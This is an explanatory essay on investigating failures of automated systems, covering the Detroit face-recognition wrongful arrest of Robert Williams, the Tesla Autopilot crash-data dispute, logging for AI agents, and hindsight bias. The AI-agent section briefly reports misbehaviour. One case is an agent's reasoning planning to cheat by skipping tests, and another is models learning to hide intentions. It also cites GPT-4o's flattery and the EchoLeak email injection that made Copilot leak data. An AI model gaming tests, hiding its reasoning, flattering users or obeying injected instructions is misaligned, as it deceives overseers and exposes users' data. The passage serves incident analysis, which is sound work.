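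The search system, from DataWorks Plus, compared the face with about 49 million driving-licence, arrest and prison photographs. It used two algorithms, one made by Rank One Computing around 2018 and the other by NEC around 2011. Each algorithm scored the database images for similarity to the thief and listed the top 243. Coulson also searched an FBI database, which returns either 50 candidates or none, and got none.

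A photograph from Williams's expired licence ranked ninth on the Rank One list. Neither algorithm listed his current licence photograph, which was also in the database, and the NEC list did not include him at all. A person chose the expired licence photograph from the 486 candidate images the software had produced, although Detroit officers later said that the computer had got it wrong, according to the ACLU.

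### Why a large database produces lookalikes

If an algorithm wrongly matches two different people only once in a million comparisons, the number of false matches depends on how many images it searches.

| Images searched | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unlocking a phone) | 0.000001 | One in a million |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 49 million | 49 | Almost 100% |

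The algorithm is equally good in every row. In the last row, even if the thief is in the database and the algorithm finds him, he is one of about 50 matches. A blurred picture makes him harder to pick out, because it lowers his score towards those of the lookalikes.

A system can discard candidates that score below a threshold. Michigan's system apparently had no effective threshold, so it filled each list with the most similar faces available, however weak the similarity. If the database had no photograph of the thief, all 486 candidates were wrong.

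This also limits what published accuracy figures can show. King's conference talk *Face Quality As a Gate for Launching Forensic Searches* (2023) cites a finding from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). With good portraits and a database of 12 million people, the best algorithms failed to rank the right person first in only about 0.1 percent of searches. That figure covers searches for people who are in the database.

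If police run 1,000 searches with an algorithm this good and the culprit is in the database in 700 of them, the algorithm ranks the right person first in about 699. In the other 300, a system that always returns a list ranks an innocent person first. The top candidate is therefore wrong in about 30 percent of all searches, although the algorithm's miss rate is still 0.1 percent. Police looking for an unknown thief cannot tell whether the thief is in the database.

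The NIST figure also depends on good portraits. In the image sets King lists from related NIST tests, even the webcam pictures averaged 38 pixels between the eyes. He knew of no large evaluation at 17 to 20 pixels, so nobody could have told Detroit how accurate this search was likely to be.

NIST found in 2019 that false-positive rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. King's research found higher false-positive rates for Black people, and the five wrongful arrests he knew of by May 2023 were all of Black men. But in the Williams case, the system would have returned full lists of possible matches whatever the thief's race, so these differences do not establish why it listed Williams.

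### The examiner and the reviewer

Coulson compares faces feature by feature and does not use the similarity score that appears directly below each photograph. She testified that she usually checks about the first 25 candidates when the picture is clear and up to 150 when it is not, but she could not remember how many she had checked in this case. Among other features, she "loved" the tip of Williams's nose, his facial hair and the thickness of his cheeks.

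Her written form covered 13 features, and she noted that eight of them were hidden or not fully visible. King argues that a face with so few pixels shows skin tone, sex and general appearance, but not the details that distinguish one person from another. If he is right, she could establish at most that Williams resembled the thief, and the software had already selected Williams for that resemblance.

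There were three signs that the match might be wrong:

- **The NEC list did not include Williams.** Coulson noticed this and, asked what she had done about it, answered "Nothing." It was a weak sign, because King doubts that such an old algorithm could handle the picture with any accuracy.
- **The FBI search returned no candidates.** Coulson did not ask why. King thinks the picture was probably too poor to search.
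- **Only the expired licence photograph appeared.** Coulson had not checked whether it was current. This was the best clue of the three, since the same algorithm had scored a newer photograph of the same man too low to list it.

No protocol required her to look at other photographs of a candidate, and as far as she knew she had followed the standard procedure.

Detroit's lawyer had Coulson confirm that two algorithms had found the picture good enough to produce lists, and that a colleague had agreed with her choice. Each point adds little support for the match. A system that fills its lists regardless of the scores will also fill them from a bad picture. The colleague, Coulson's supervisor's supervisor, received the thief's picture beside Williams's, without the other candidates or the form that rated the thief's picture "poor". She approved the lead four minutes later. A presentation from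 Courthouse Libraries BC suggests asking whether the second reviewer knew the first one's decision, and this reviewer knew it before she looked. Sending her the thief's picture with ten candidates, without marking Coulson's choice, would have properly tested whether she would choose the same man.

### A witness who had seen only the video

Detroit's intelligence unit passed the lead on without making its own comparison. The detective who took over the case in May 2019 first tried to show photographs to the store's staff. One salesperson had spoken to the thief for about 25 seconds, but Shinola did not want to make its employees appear in court. So the detective turned to a security contractor who had never seen the thief in person but had watched the same video as the police.

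According to the ACLU, another detective told her that face recognition had already produced a match. She then compared six photographs with a still she had brought, while the detective in charge, who knew which man was the suspect, stood a few feet away. She picked Williams. She was in effect repeating Coulson's comparison, but she had less training than Coulson and had been prompted more.

Telling the witness about the match was an obvious mistake, but the line-up would have been unreliable even without it. Police usually suspect someone for a separate reason, such as a fingerprint, so the line-up adds information about his face. But Williams was in the line-up only because his face resembled the one in the picture. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitnesses, makes this point in Biometric Update's *Black woman matched by facial recognition alleges police misconduct in lawsuit*.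 He argues that a search with enough reference images will always find someone who looks like the person in the picture, and that witnesses usually assume the right person is among the photographs.

An investigator could separate the two effects by showing the still and the six photographs to people who know nothing about the case. Half of them would also hear that software had found a match among the six, without learning which one. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

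| What participants hear | Pick Williams | Pick one of the other five | Pick nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 15% | 45% |
| That there is a match | 60% | 25% | 15% |

In the first row, participants pick Williams about 13 times as often as the average filler, although his face is the only evidence they have against him. Mentioning the match adds another 20 points in the second row. If the real results looked like these, not mentioning the match would have removed only a third of the risk to Williams.

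### What the magistrate did not learn

The detective wrote the warrant request on the day of the line-up. It stated that face recognition had come "back with a hit" for Williams, and that the contractor had picked him out of six photographs. The ACLU alleges that it left out most of what would have made a reader doubt this:

- The contractor had not seen the theft and had known about the match.
- The picture was dark and blurred, and a cap partly hid the face.
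- The matching photograph came from an expired licence, and the search had not listed the current one.
- The detective believed that the same man had robbed other shops, and police had a number plate from those thefts that had no link to Williams.

A sergeant from the timekeeping section, with no investigative experience, approved the request because nobody from the detective's chain of command was in the office. The detective did not send the video to the prosecutors or the magistrate. They received what looked like two pieces of evidence, a match and an identification, and nothing in the request showed that both came from the same few seconds of film.

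Wayne County's prosecutor later apologised and said the case should not have been issued based on the police investigation, the Daily Herald reports. But her office had authorised the warrant and could have asked to see the video first.

### "An investigative lead only"

Police forces generally hold that a face match is only a lead. The Michigan report on Williams carried a warning in bold capitals that it was neither a positive identification nor probable cause for an arrest. The US Justice Department had taken the same position in its 2017 guidance. Coulson described her task as finding a "viable candidate" for police to look into. DataWorks Plus did not answer reporters' questions about the case, but according to the ACLU, the company had warned Detroit when bidding for a contract that some pictures might be "unsearchable" unless someone corrected the angle and lighting. James Craig, Detroit's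 police chief at the time, said the technology, used alone, would misidentify people 96 percent of the time.

This position describes the software accurately, but it protects a suspect only if the police go on to investigate. In this case, the line-up was almost the whole investigation. According to the ACLU, the detectives did not take statements from people who had been in the store, collect fingerprints or check where Williams was at the time of the theft. He was driving home from work, outside Detroit.

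Craig's figure was probably a rough guess, but it shows how much the choice of follow-up matters. If it is right, four leads in 100 name the right person. Suppose a witness who has seen only the video picks a guilty suspect 80 percent of the time and an innocent lookalike 50 percent of the time. Suppose also that a number plate from the crime leads to a guilty suspect 80 percent of the time and to an innocent one 1 percent of the time.

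| Evidence added to the match | Guilty suspects it supports | Innocent suspects it supports | Chance that a supported suspect is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line-up with a witness to the video | 3.2 | 48 | 6% |
| Number plate | 3.2 | about 1 | 77% |

The line-up barely improves on the original 4 percent because it tests for the same resemblance that produced the lead, whereas the number plate does not depend on what anyone looks like.

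Police had time for a better check, as more than four months passed between the warrant and the arrest. When officers questioned Williams after he had spent a night in jail, he held the still next to his face, and they realised he was not the man in it. An officer could have made that comparison by visiting him at home before anyone asked for a warrant.

The same step failed in other Detroit cases. ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* attributes every known wrongful arrest that followed a face match in the city to a line-up based on that match. Besides Williams, police wrongly arrested Michael Oliver and Porcha Woodruff. The organisation represents people suing the police, and a list of wrongful arrests cannot show how often such line-ups led to the right person. But the repeated failures make it less likely that one detective's carelessness fully explains the problem.

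### Where the failures belong

Coulson was an operator in this chain, and the detective was too, because he passed her result to a magistrate with the authority to approve the arrest.

| Failure | Type | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The picture was too poor to identify anyone | Input failure | Strong |
| The system filled its lists however low the scores were, and nothing stopped an examiner from searching with a bad picture | Organisational factor | Strong |
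| The algorithm ranked an innocent man ninth | Not shown to be a model failure | The thief may not have been in the database |
| The report to Detroit left out the "poor" rating, the scores and the other candidates | Interface failure | Strong, but its effect is uncertain |
| Coulson did not follow up the signs of a wrong match | Mainly an organisational factor | No protocol required it |
| The detective relied on a line-up with someone who had not seen the thief | Operator failure and organisational factor | Strong on what he did; weaker on what his peers would have done |
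| The detective left doubts out of the warrant request | Operator failure | Mostly from the complaint |
| Detroit had no face-recognition policy at the time of the search and had not trained the detective to judge a lead | Organisational factor | Mostly from the complaint |

King, Williams's own expert, concluded that the software did what the State Police had configured it to do. To show that the model failed, an investigator would have to identify the thief, confirm that his photograph was in the database, and establish how the algorithm was specified to perform on a picture this bad.

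Correcting the interface failure might not have prevented the arrest. Coulson rated the picture "poor" on a form that the State Police did not send to Detroit, but the detective could see that for himself, and he had the printed warning. The scores might have misled him, because they are not probabilities and each algorithm has its own scale.

The detective's conduct comes closest to operator failure in the strict sense. He had a clear warning, and he had months and the authority to investigate further. Craig called the work "sloppy", and Detroit's city attorney acknowledged police misconduct, according to Michigan Public (2021). The other Detroit arrests suggest that colleagues might have relied on the same kind of line-up. If so, his decision to rely on one was partly a departmental habit. His warrant request is harder to excuse, because he did not need training in face recognition to know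 that his witness had not been in the store.

*Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (White, 2024) reports that Detroit paid Williams $300,000 under the 2024 settlement. The main changes, listed in ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation's Strongest Police Department Policy*, bar police from arresting someone on a face match alone, or on a match followed directly by a line-up. Police also may not hold the line-up without independent and reliable evidence linking the person to the crime, and examiners must disclose weaknesses in their searches. Under these rules, the contractor would not have seen Williams's photograph unless the detective had first found other evidence against him.

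Detroit police had tightened their rules before the arrest. In April 2019, the department's intelligence unit began requiring a check of picture quality and a second examiner's review, but it did not apply these requirements to earlier leads. In September, the department banned face recognition in cases of non-violent theft. The warrant for Williams had been issued a few weeks earlier, and nobody re-examined it. The settlement requires an audit of all cases since 2017 in which police used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. A similar audit in September 2019 could have found his case more than three months before he was arrested.

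## What records are needed to find the cause?

Detroit's audit of old face-recognition cases is limited to the records that police and examiners kept. The examiner in the Williams case could not remember how many candidates she had looked at. A log of the photographs she opened would have shown the number.

### Records for each test

The five tests for separating failures of the model, the interface and the operator use different records, so one missing record can make a test impossible even if every other record survives.

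| Test | Records it needs | Example from an earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| Input check | The data the system received, with the source and date of each item | At Minab, the age of the satellite images remains unclear |
| Replay | The software version, settings and instructions, and the exact output | Uber reran the Tempe crash on newer software, which tested a repair |
| Screen | What the display showed, and when | On the Vincennes, investigators could not recover the captain's console actions |
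| Substitution | The same case at its original pace, and what the operator did with it | In the Williams case, the pictures and candidate lists survived, so other examiners could repeat the comparison |
| Time, authority and rules | Timestamps, messages up the chain, and the rules in force that day | Detroit tightened its rules between the face search and the arrest |

Timestamps from different devices can show events in the wrong order if the devices' clocks disagree. Suppose a phone system logs a supervisor's call at 14:03:10 and a computer logs an alert at 14:03:14. The alert seems to have come four seconds after the call. If the computer's clock was six seconds ahead of the phone system's, the alert came two seconds before the call, and the operator could have mentioned it to the supervisor.

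### The missing Tesla data

The records of one fatal crash survived, but the people who needed them did not get them for more than five years. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out the facts. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Card Sound Road, an unlit rural road in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was steering, and McGee was pressing the accelerator to go 62 mph. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-intersection and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

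After a crash, a Tesla collects its data into a "snapshot", which the company can use to make a video of what the car detected and planned. Angulo and the family of Benavides Leon sued Tesla and wanted the snapshot. The history below comes from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) and from Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*.

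| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 2019 | The car sends the snapshot to Tesla, receives an automatic confirmation and marks its own copy for deletion |
| About two months later | A police investigator takes two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician tells him the data are corrupted |
| From May 2023 | The plaintiffs ask for the crash data; Tesla finds camera video and some logs but no snapshot |
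| May 2024 | Tesla tells the court it has produced all the log data it has |
| August 2024 | The plaintiffs obtain the two computers from the Florida Highway Patrol |
| October 2024 | A hacker working for the plaintiffs finds the snapshot in a copy of the Autopilot computer's memory, with proof that Tesla had received it |
| April 2025 | The court orders Tesla to repay the plaintiffs' costs |

The data were on Tesla's servers all along, but the company said it had searched its index for the computer's identity number and the trip's number, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding and trying to destroy evidence. Judge Beth Bloom found too little evidence of that and called Tesla's conduct a negligent failure. Tesla's lawyer told Thadani and Siddiqui that the company had been "clumsy".

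The copy in the car was also at risk. The service technician testified that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, but Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding that the computer had transmitted data that day. According to an expert for the plaintiffs, switching it on can start software updates that threaten the stored data. The hacker avoided this by working from a forensic copy. The wreck itself can also disappear. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), a lawyer advises Tesla owners to have their insurer put a wrecked car on hold until they know what happened.

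### What the data showed

At 62 mph, a car covers about 91 feet a second, so the distances in the evidence convert easily into times.

| Evidence | Distance | Time at 62 mph |
|---|---|---|
| McGee's clear view of the intersection, had he looked up | At least 1,000 feet | 11 seconds |
| Radar detects the Tahoe, according to the plaintiffs | Over 350 feet | Almost 4 seconds |
| The rebuilt video shows the car detecting a vehicle | About 170 feet | 1.9 seconds |
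| Autopilot shuts off with a visual alert | About 150 feet | 1.65 seconds |
| The video shows the car detecting a pedestrian | About 116 feet | 1.3 seconds |

Tesla argued that the video proved McGee had time to react. The plaintiffs pointed out that the car had planned a path straight through the Tahoe and had not warned him that the road was ending. Both sides were right about the video.

The difference between 170 and 350 feet matters more. A car braking at 8 metres per second squared needs about 157 feet to stop from 62 mph. Braking from 170 feet would have avoided the Tahoe only if it reached full force within about a seventh of a second, while braking from 350 feet would have left room to spare. The radar figure comes from log data that Tesla did not at first hand over.

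However, nobody could tell from the logs what the car should have done after detecting something. Tesla says that its automatic braking covered only objects in the car's lane and that no car sold in 2019 would have stopped. One of the plaintiffs' own experts never firmly concluded that emergency braking should have activated, and the two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled it. The lack of a warning is easier to classify. The car had detected a stop sign, the road's edge, a pedestrian and the Tahoe but gave no audible alert, which is an interface failure. It would also be a model failure if the collision warning was specified to cover a vehicle parked beyond the end of the road.

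Older records were just as informative. In the three months he had owned the car, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He would often pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and continue using Autopilot. On the final trip, he had received one strikeout and was one chime away from another. This history is good evidence of how he used the system, and it shows that the car had warned him many times. According to the summary judgment order, Tesla logged the misuse but did not retrain him or significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

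### What does 33 percent measure?

In August 2025, a jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent, according to Marquette University Law School. Tesla's share of the compensation was just over $42 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Michigan Public (2025) reports that Tesla expected to pay at most $172 million because of a pre-trial agreement, though the two sides dispute what the agreement means.

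Tesla asked the judge to overturn the verdict. She refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supported" it (Carrier Management, 2026). The case then went to a federal appeals court. *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) describes the plaintiffs' arguments there in September. In November, Tesla was urging the court to vacate the verdict, according to *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026).

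The percentages divide the blame so that the court can divide the compensation. Unlike degrees of responsibility, they have to add up to 100. Both sides agreed that McGee could have avoided the crash, or made it less severe, by doing his part as the driver. If limiting Autopilot to highways would also have prevented the crash, then McGee's inattention and Tesla's design were both necessary for it, and each has a degree of responsibility of 1.

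The evidence for that second condition was weaker. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have looked for his phone and crashed even without Autopilot, and drivers not using it have run the same stop sign. But Bloom let the case go to trial because she found enough evidence that defects in Autopilot were a "substantial factor" in the injuries. She noted that McGee had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*). Her ruling left the jury to decide how strong the connection was.

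An engineer could not use the 33 percent to choose a repair, because it does not show how much weight the jurors gave to each of the plaintiffs' arguments. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have kept Autopilot off such roads, monitored drivers better, made the car brake for objects outside its lane, and given better warnings.

It may even include conduct that could not have caused the crash. In its motion for a new trial, Tesla (2025) argued that the dispute over the snapshot was irrelevant and had prejudiced the jury. A person familiar with the company's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute probably had a "significant impact on the verdict". Tesla has an interest in saying so, and nobody can test the claim by rerunning the trial without that evidence. McGee had settled and was not a defendant, so he had no lawyer in court to argue for a smaller share of the blame.

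### Records for AI agents

The Tesla snapshot had a known format and location in the car. An AI agent that reads web pages, writes code and sends messages produces records in many places, and there is no standard package for them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a framework for deciding what to look for and what to keep.

Suppose a housing association uses an agent to manage repairs. A tenant reports a broken boiler, and the agent books an engineer. The agent then reads an email from the flat next door saying that "the boiler" works again, and cancels the visit. The tenant spends a freezing weekend without heat. The framework sorts possible causes into three classes.

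| Class | What it covers | Possible cause in the boiler case |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training and feedback data, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), and the code that connects the model to its tools (the scaffolding) | The scaffolding drops flat numbers before passing emails to the model |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information available | Two neighbours with the same surname report boiler faults in the same week |
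| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly | The agent takes the neighbour's email to be about this boiler |

The last class is closest to the harm, and the other two help explain it. Ezell and colleagues took the four kinds of cognitive error from research on human mistakes, but use them only to describe behaviour, without assuming that agents think as people do.

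To test these possibilities, investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools. Because some of this is sensitive, the framework separates what belongs in the first report from what a company should keep in case investigators ask for it.

| Information | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the parts that are not sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, with timestamps |
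| System documentation and access | The exact version, links to public documents, and settings that are not sensitive | Records of each change, training details and, for severe incidents, access to the same version |
| Tools | Each tool's name, version, abilities and access requirements | What the agent did with the tool, what came back, and any errors |

In the boiler case, the original email has a flat number, but the text that reached the model may not. A separate log for each component would show whether the number was lost along the way. With only the agent's final message, an investigator would probably conclude that the model had misread the email, and the association might pay for a better model that would receive the same incomplete text.

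Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a vulnerability researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Public advisories do not show whether the model mistook the instructions for the user's own or recognized that they came from someone else and followed them anyway. Investigators would need the logs and the model's written reasoning to find out.

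The framework has no class for the person working with the agent. It would record the tenant's email and the agent's cancellation, but not whether a housing officer saw the cancellation on a screen or had time to reverse it. An investigation of a human–AI team would need those records too. The standard form for clinical AI described earlier at least includes a question about the user's role. The framework's value is also unproven, since the paper applies it to only one incident, EchoLeak, using public information.

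### Why a replay may not reproduce the failure

Providers can change a system without changing its name. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o and found that it had become excessively flattering. The company suspected that several changes that had each looked beneficial had together caused the problem. The next month, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up claims of "white genocide" in unrelated conversations. An investigator who recorded only the model's name would miss either change, so Ezell and colleagues want companies to log every change to a system's training, instructions and scaffolding.

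Random variation is a second obstacle. Language models usually sample each word at random from several likely ones, so a rare error may appear only after many runs.

| How often the error occurs | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 14 |
| 1 in 20 | 59 |
| 1 in 50 | 149 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |

If the agent cancels the wrong repair in one of every 50 runs on average, an investigator who repeats the run 50 times has a 36 percent chance of seeing no error. Recording the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of random choices, can make it possible to repeat a run exactly, but hardware differences may change the output.

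The agent's environment also changes. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer-service agent that gives generic advice whenever a limit on requests stops it from reading a customer's order history. If an investigator reran the case when there were few requests, the agent would read the history and answer correctly. Only the original error message from the order system would reveal the cause.

The reasoning that many agents write out before they act can also be useful evidence. During one evaluation, an OpenAI agent's written reasoning included a plan to cheat by skipping tests. But such text does not always reflect how a model reached its output, and training that penalises bad intentions in the text can lead models to hide them. An investigator should therefore treat written reasoning as a lead. In the boiler case, removing the neighbour's email and rerunning the agent many times would test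 the email's influence better than reading the agent's reasoning. If the agent still cancelled the repair as often, the email was not the reason, even if the written reasoning cited it.

### What does the law require?

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces, the log must cover at least the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who checked the result. In the Williams case, such a log would have preserved the picture and the examiners' names, but not necessarily the scores or the number of candidates the examiner opened.

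Suppliers of high-risk systems and organisations that use them must keep the logs they control for a suitable period of at least six months. Six months can be too short. Police arrested Williams about ten months after the face search, and the plaintiffs in the Tesla case first asked for the crash data four years after the crash.

The supplier must report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if someone has died. It must not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes until it has told the authorities.

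These duties do not apply yet. They were to begin in August 2026, but The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment moved the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as policing and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have to report serious incidents. A 2025 draft of the code of practice for these developers asked for a root-cause analysis, but Ezell and colleagues noted at the time that the EU had not explained how to do one.

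The Act excludes systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover a targeting system like Maven even if a European army used it. The US Defense Department adopted a principle in 2020 that its AI should be "traceable", with auditable methods, data sources and documentation. The principle concerns how the department develops and understands a system, and does not by itself require anyone to log each targeting decision or show the logs to outside investigators.

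The United States has a firmer rule for road crashes. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report serious crashes in which automated driving or driver assistance such as Autopilot was active within 30 seconds of impact. A 2025 amendment gave them five days to do so. McGee's crash happened before the rule existed, but even if the rule had applied, it would not have given the plaintiffs the snapshot, because it requires a report rather than the raw data. Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep some details confidential, including the software version.

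### The flight recorder

The plaintiffs in the Tesla case compared the car's computer to an aircraft's "black box". Airliners carry recorders that survive crashes and keep at least the last 25 hours of flight data. After an accident, government investigators take custody of the recorders. The car instead sent its data to Tesla, which had a stake in the findings, and then immediately marked its own copy for deletion.

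Flight recorders have gaps too. In January 2024, a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound, and it recorded over the event because nobody stopped it in time. Congress has since required 25 hours of sound on new airliners. Airliners also do not have to carry a camera that films the pilots, like the one in the Uber test car that showed what the operator was looking at.

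### Privacy, secrecy and cost

Pilots' unions have long opposed cockpit cameras, and other workers could also object to software that records every glance and click. Activity logs also contain customers' messages, locations and sometimes medical details. As a compromise, US law lets the NTSB publish a transcript of the relevant parts of a cockpit sound recording, but not the recording itself. For AI logs, Ezell and colleagues suggest a default storage period that companies extend if an incident needs investigating, and longer storage for riskier tasks. In 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered to store nothing for approved customers. Storing nothing protects privacy but rules out most of the tests described here, so it is hard to justify where an error could injure someone.

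Companies also want to protect trade secrets and may fear that good logs will help the people suing them. To protect trade secrets, investigators can examine a system on the company's premises, and courts can seal papers, as happened with the sanctions order against Tesla. The fear about lawsuits is partly mistaken, since logs can also help the defence. Tesla's lawyer told the jury that the recovered snapshot was "amazingly helpful". Classified military records are harder to open to outsiders.

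Text logs are cheap enough to keep. Suppose an agent handles a million tasks a day and writes one megabyte of logs for each. Six months of logs would fill about 180 terabytes, which would cost $3,600 a month to store at $20 per terabyte. Video from several cameras on every car would cost far more. Saving only the moments around a crash, as Tesla's snapshots do, costs less but loses the near-misses that could reveal a hazard before it kills anyone.

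## Why do investigations stop early or settle on the wrong cause?

Even with complete logs, someone has to decide how far back to look and which finding to call the cause. That person usually knows how the event ended and often works for an institution that would prefer some answers to others.

### Knowing how it ended

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), gave people a short account of a war between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. Readers who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34 percent chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57 percent. People who were falsely told that a different outcome had occurred also thought that outcome likelier. In a follow-up experiment, people tried to answer as they would have without knowing the result, but still overestimated what they would have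 foreseen.

Hindsight bias affects which evidence an investigator notices. Someone who knows that the Vincennes shot down an airliner will look straight at the altitude on the console, but for the crew it was one of about ten items on a readout during a gunfight.

Outcome bias is a separate problem, in which a person knows exactly what risks the decision-maker faced but still judges the decision by its result. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Jonathan Baron and John Hershey, 1988) described a surgeon's choice to operate on a man with heart disease, when 8 percent of such patients die from the operation. Participants rated the decision as worse if the man died than if he lived, although they knew everything the surgeon knew. Participants who were asked said that outcomes should not count. If 100 surgeons made the same choice, about eight would lose a patient, and a review board that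 examined only the deaths would see about eight apparently poor decisions and none of the identical ones after which the patient lived.

Experts also judge decisions more harshly when the outcome is worse. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, had 112 anaesthetists review 21 cases in which patients had been injured. Some reviewers read that the injury was temporary and others that it was permanent. Describing the injury as permanent lowered the share of ratings that called the care appropriate by an average of 31 percentage points.

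A bad result can be evidence of bad work, so it is fair to object to calling all of this bias. Suppose a fifth of a railway's signallers are careless, and that a careless signaller has an accident in 10 percent of difficult shifts and a careful one in 1 percent. After an accident, the chance that the signaller was careless rises from 20 percent to 71 percent. But this reasoning applies only when the investigator does not know what the signaller did. If the logs show that she made every required check, the investigator should judge those checks, because counting the accident against her as well would use the same evidence twice.

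The substitution test works because a second reviewer can be kept from learning the outcome, which the investigator can't forget. When the test is impractical, arguing for the other possibilities can help. Arkes, Faust and colleagues (1988), in *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias*, found less bias among neuropsychologists who first had to give a reason why each possible diagnosis might have been correct. After a targeting error, an investigator could similarly write down why the building could reasonably have looked like a naval base before listing the signs that it was a school.

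### Where the search stops

Every cause has earlier causes, so an investigator has to stop somewhere. According to Jens Rasmussen's *Human Error and the Problem of Causality in Analysis of Accidents* (1990), people stop when they run out of information, when they reach an abnormal event familiar enough to serve as an explanation, or when they find something they know how to fix.

Suppose a water company uses a program to set the pressure in its pipes. On a freezing night, the program recommends raising the pressure, the controller agrees, and a main bursts and floods a street.

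| Finding | Remedy | Who could carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| The controller accepted a bad recommendation | Retrain the controller | Her supervisor |
| The program had little data from very cold nights | Add data and retrain the program | The software supplier |
| The company had removed its frost sensors to save money | Put them back | The company's directors |
| The regulator's price limits rewarded cuts in maintenance | Change the limits | The regulator |

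All four findings may be true. The supervisor will probably stop at the first one, because controllers do make mistakes and she can book a training course that afternoon. An engineer might stop at the second for a similar reason.

Rasmussen also pointed out that where an investigation stops depends on its purpose. Someone assigning responsibility looks for a person who made a mistake while in control of their actions, but someone improving the system looks for the point where an effective change would be easiest, which may be elsewhere in the chain. He thought investigators often stop when they reach a person partly because it is hard to trace the causes further back. Engineers can test the physical explanation for a sensor's reading, whereas a controller's decision depends on what she noticed and expected.

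Some evidence suggests that remedies influence findings. In *What You Find Is Not Always What You Fix* (2010), Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel interviewed 22 Swedish accident investigators and found that factors other than the causes, such as a remedy's cost and feasibility, shaped the investigators' recommendations. Because the study relies on investigators' own accounts, it can't show how often they miss an important cause.

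Stopping at a cause that can be fixed is also partly sensible. A water company would choose badly if it spent a year studying price regulation while its pressure program still ran on poor winter data. The harm comes from presenting a practical stopping point as if there were no further causes. A report can avoid this by saying why each line of inquiry ended. The next investigator will know where to continue after reading "We stopped because the regulator is outside our authority", but not after reading only "the root cause was controller error".

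### The nearest person

Investigators looking for someone who was in control can easily find the operator of an automated system. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that an operator can absorb the blame for the failure of a system they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

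One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel went out when the system sent the signal to close a relief valve. The valve stuck open, but operators took the dark light to mean that it had closed, and the reactor lost cooling water for more than two hours. The explanation that the operators failed to notice an open valve is accurate, but it omits that the panel showed the command and not the valve's position.

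Investigations can stop at the operator because the operator's part is easy to describe. One person pressed a button at a known time, while dozens of engineers and managers may have shaped the screen that person was using over several years.

Elish works from a few well-known cases, so she cannot show how common the pattern is. The term "moral crumple zone" also applies only if the person had little control. The Uber operator only partly fits, because an attentive driver could have braked in time. The term describes the criminal outcome, in which nobody else was held liable, better than it describes the finding that the operator's distraction contributed to the death.

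### How people divide blame between drivers and cars

*Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) tested how people assign blame when a primary and a secondary driver share control of a car. Participants read about cases in which the car killed a pedestrian. The secondary driver could override the primary one, and either could be a person or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the person. The researchers warned that the public might therefore underreact to faults in automated cars, and that juries might regulate them poorly.

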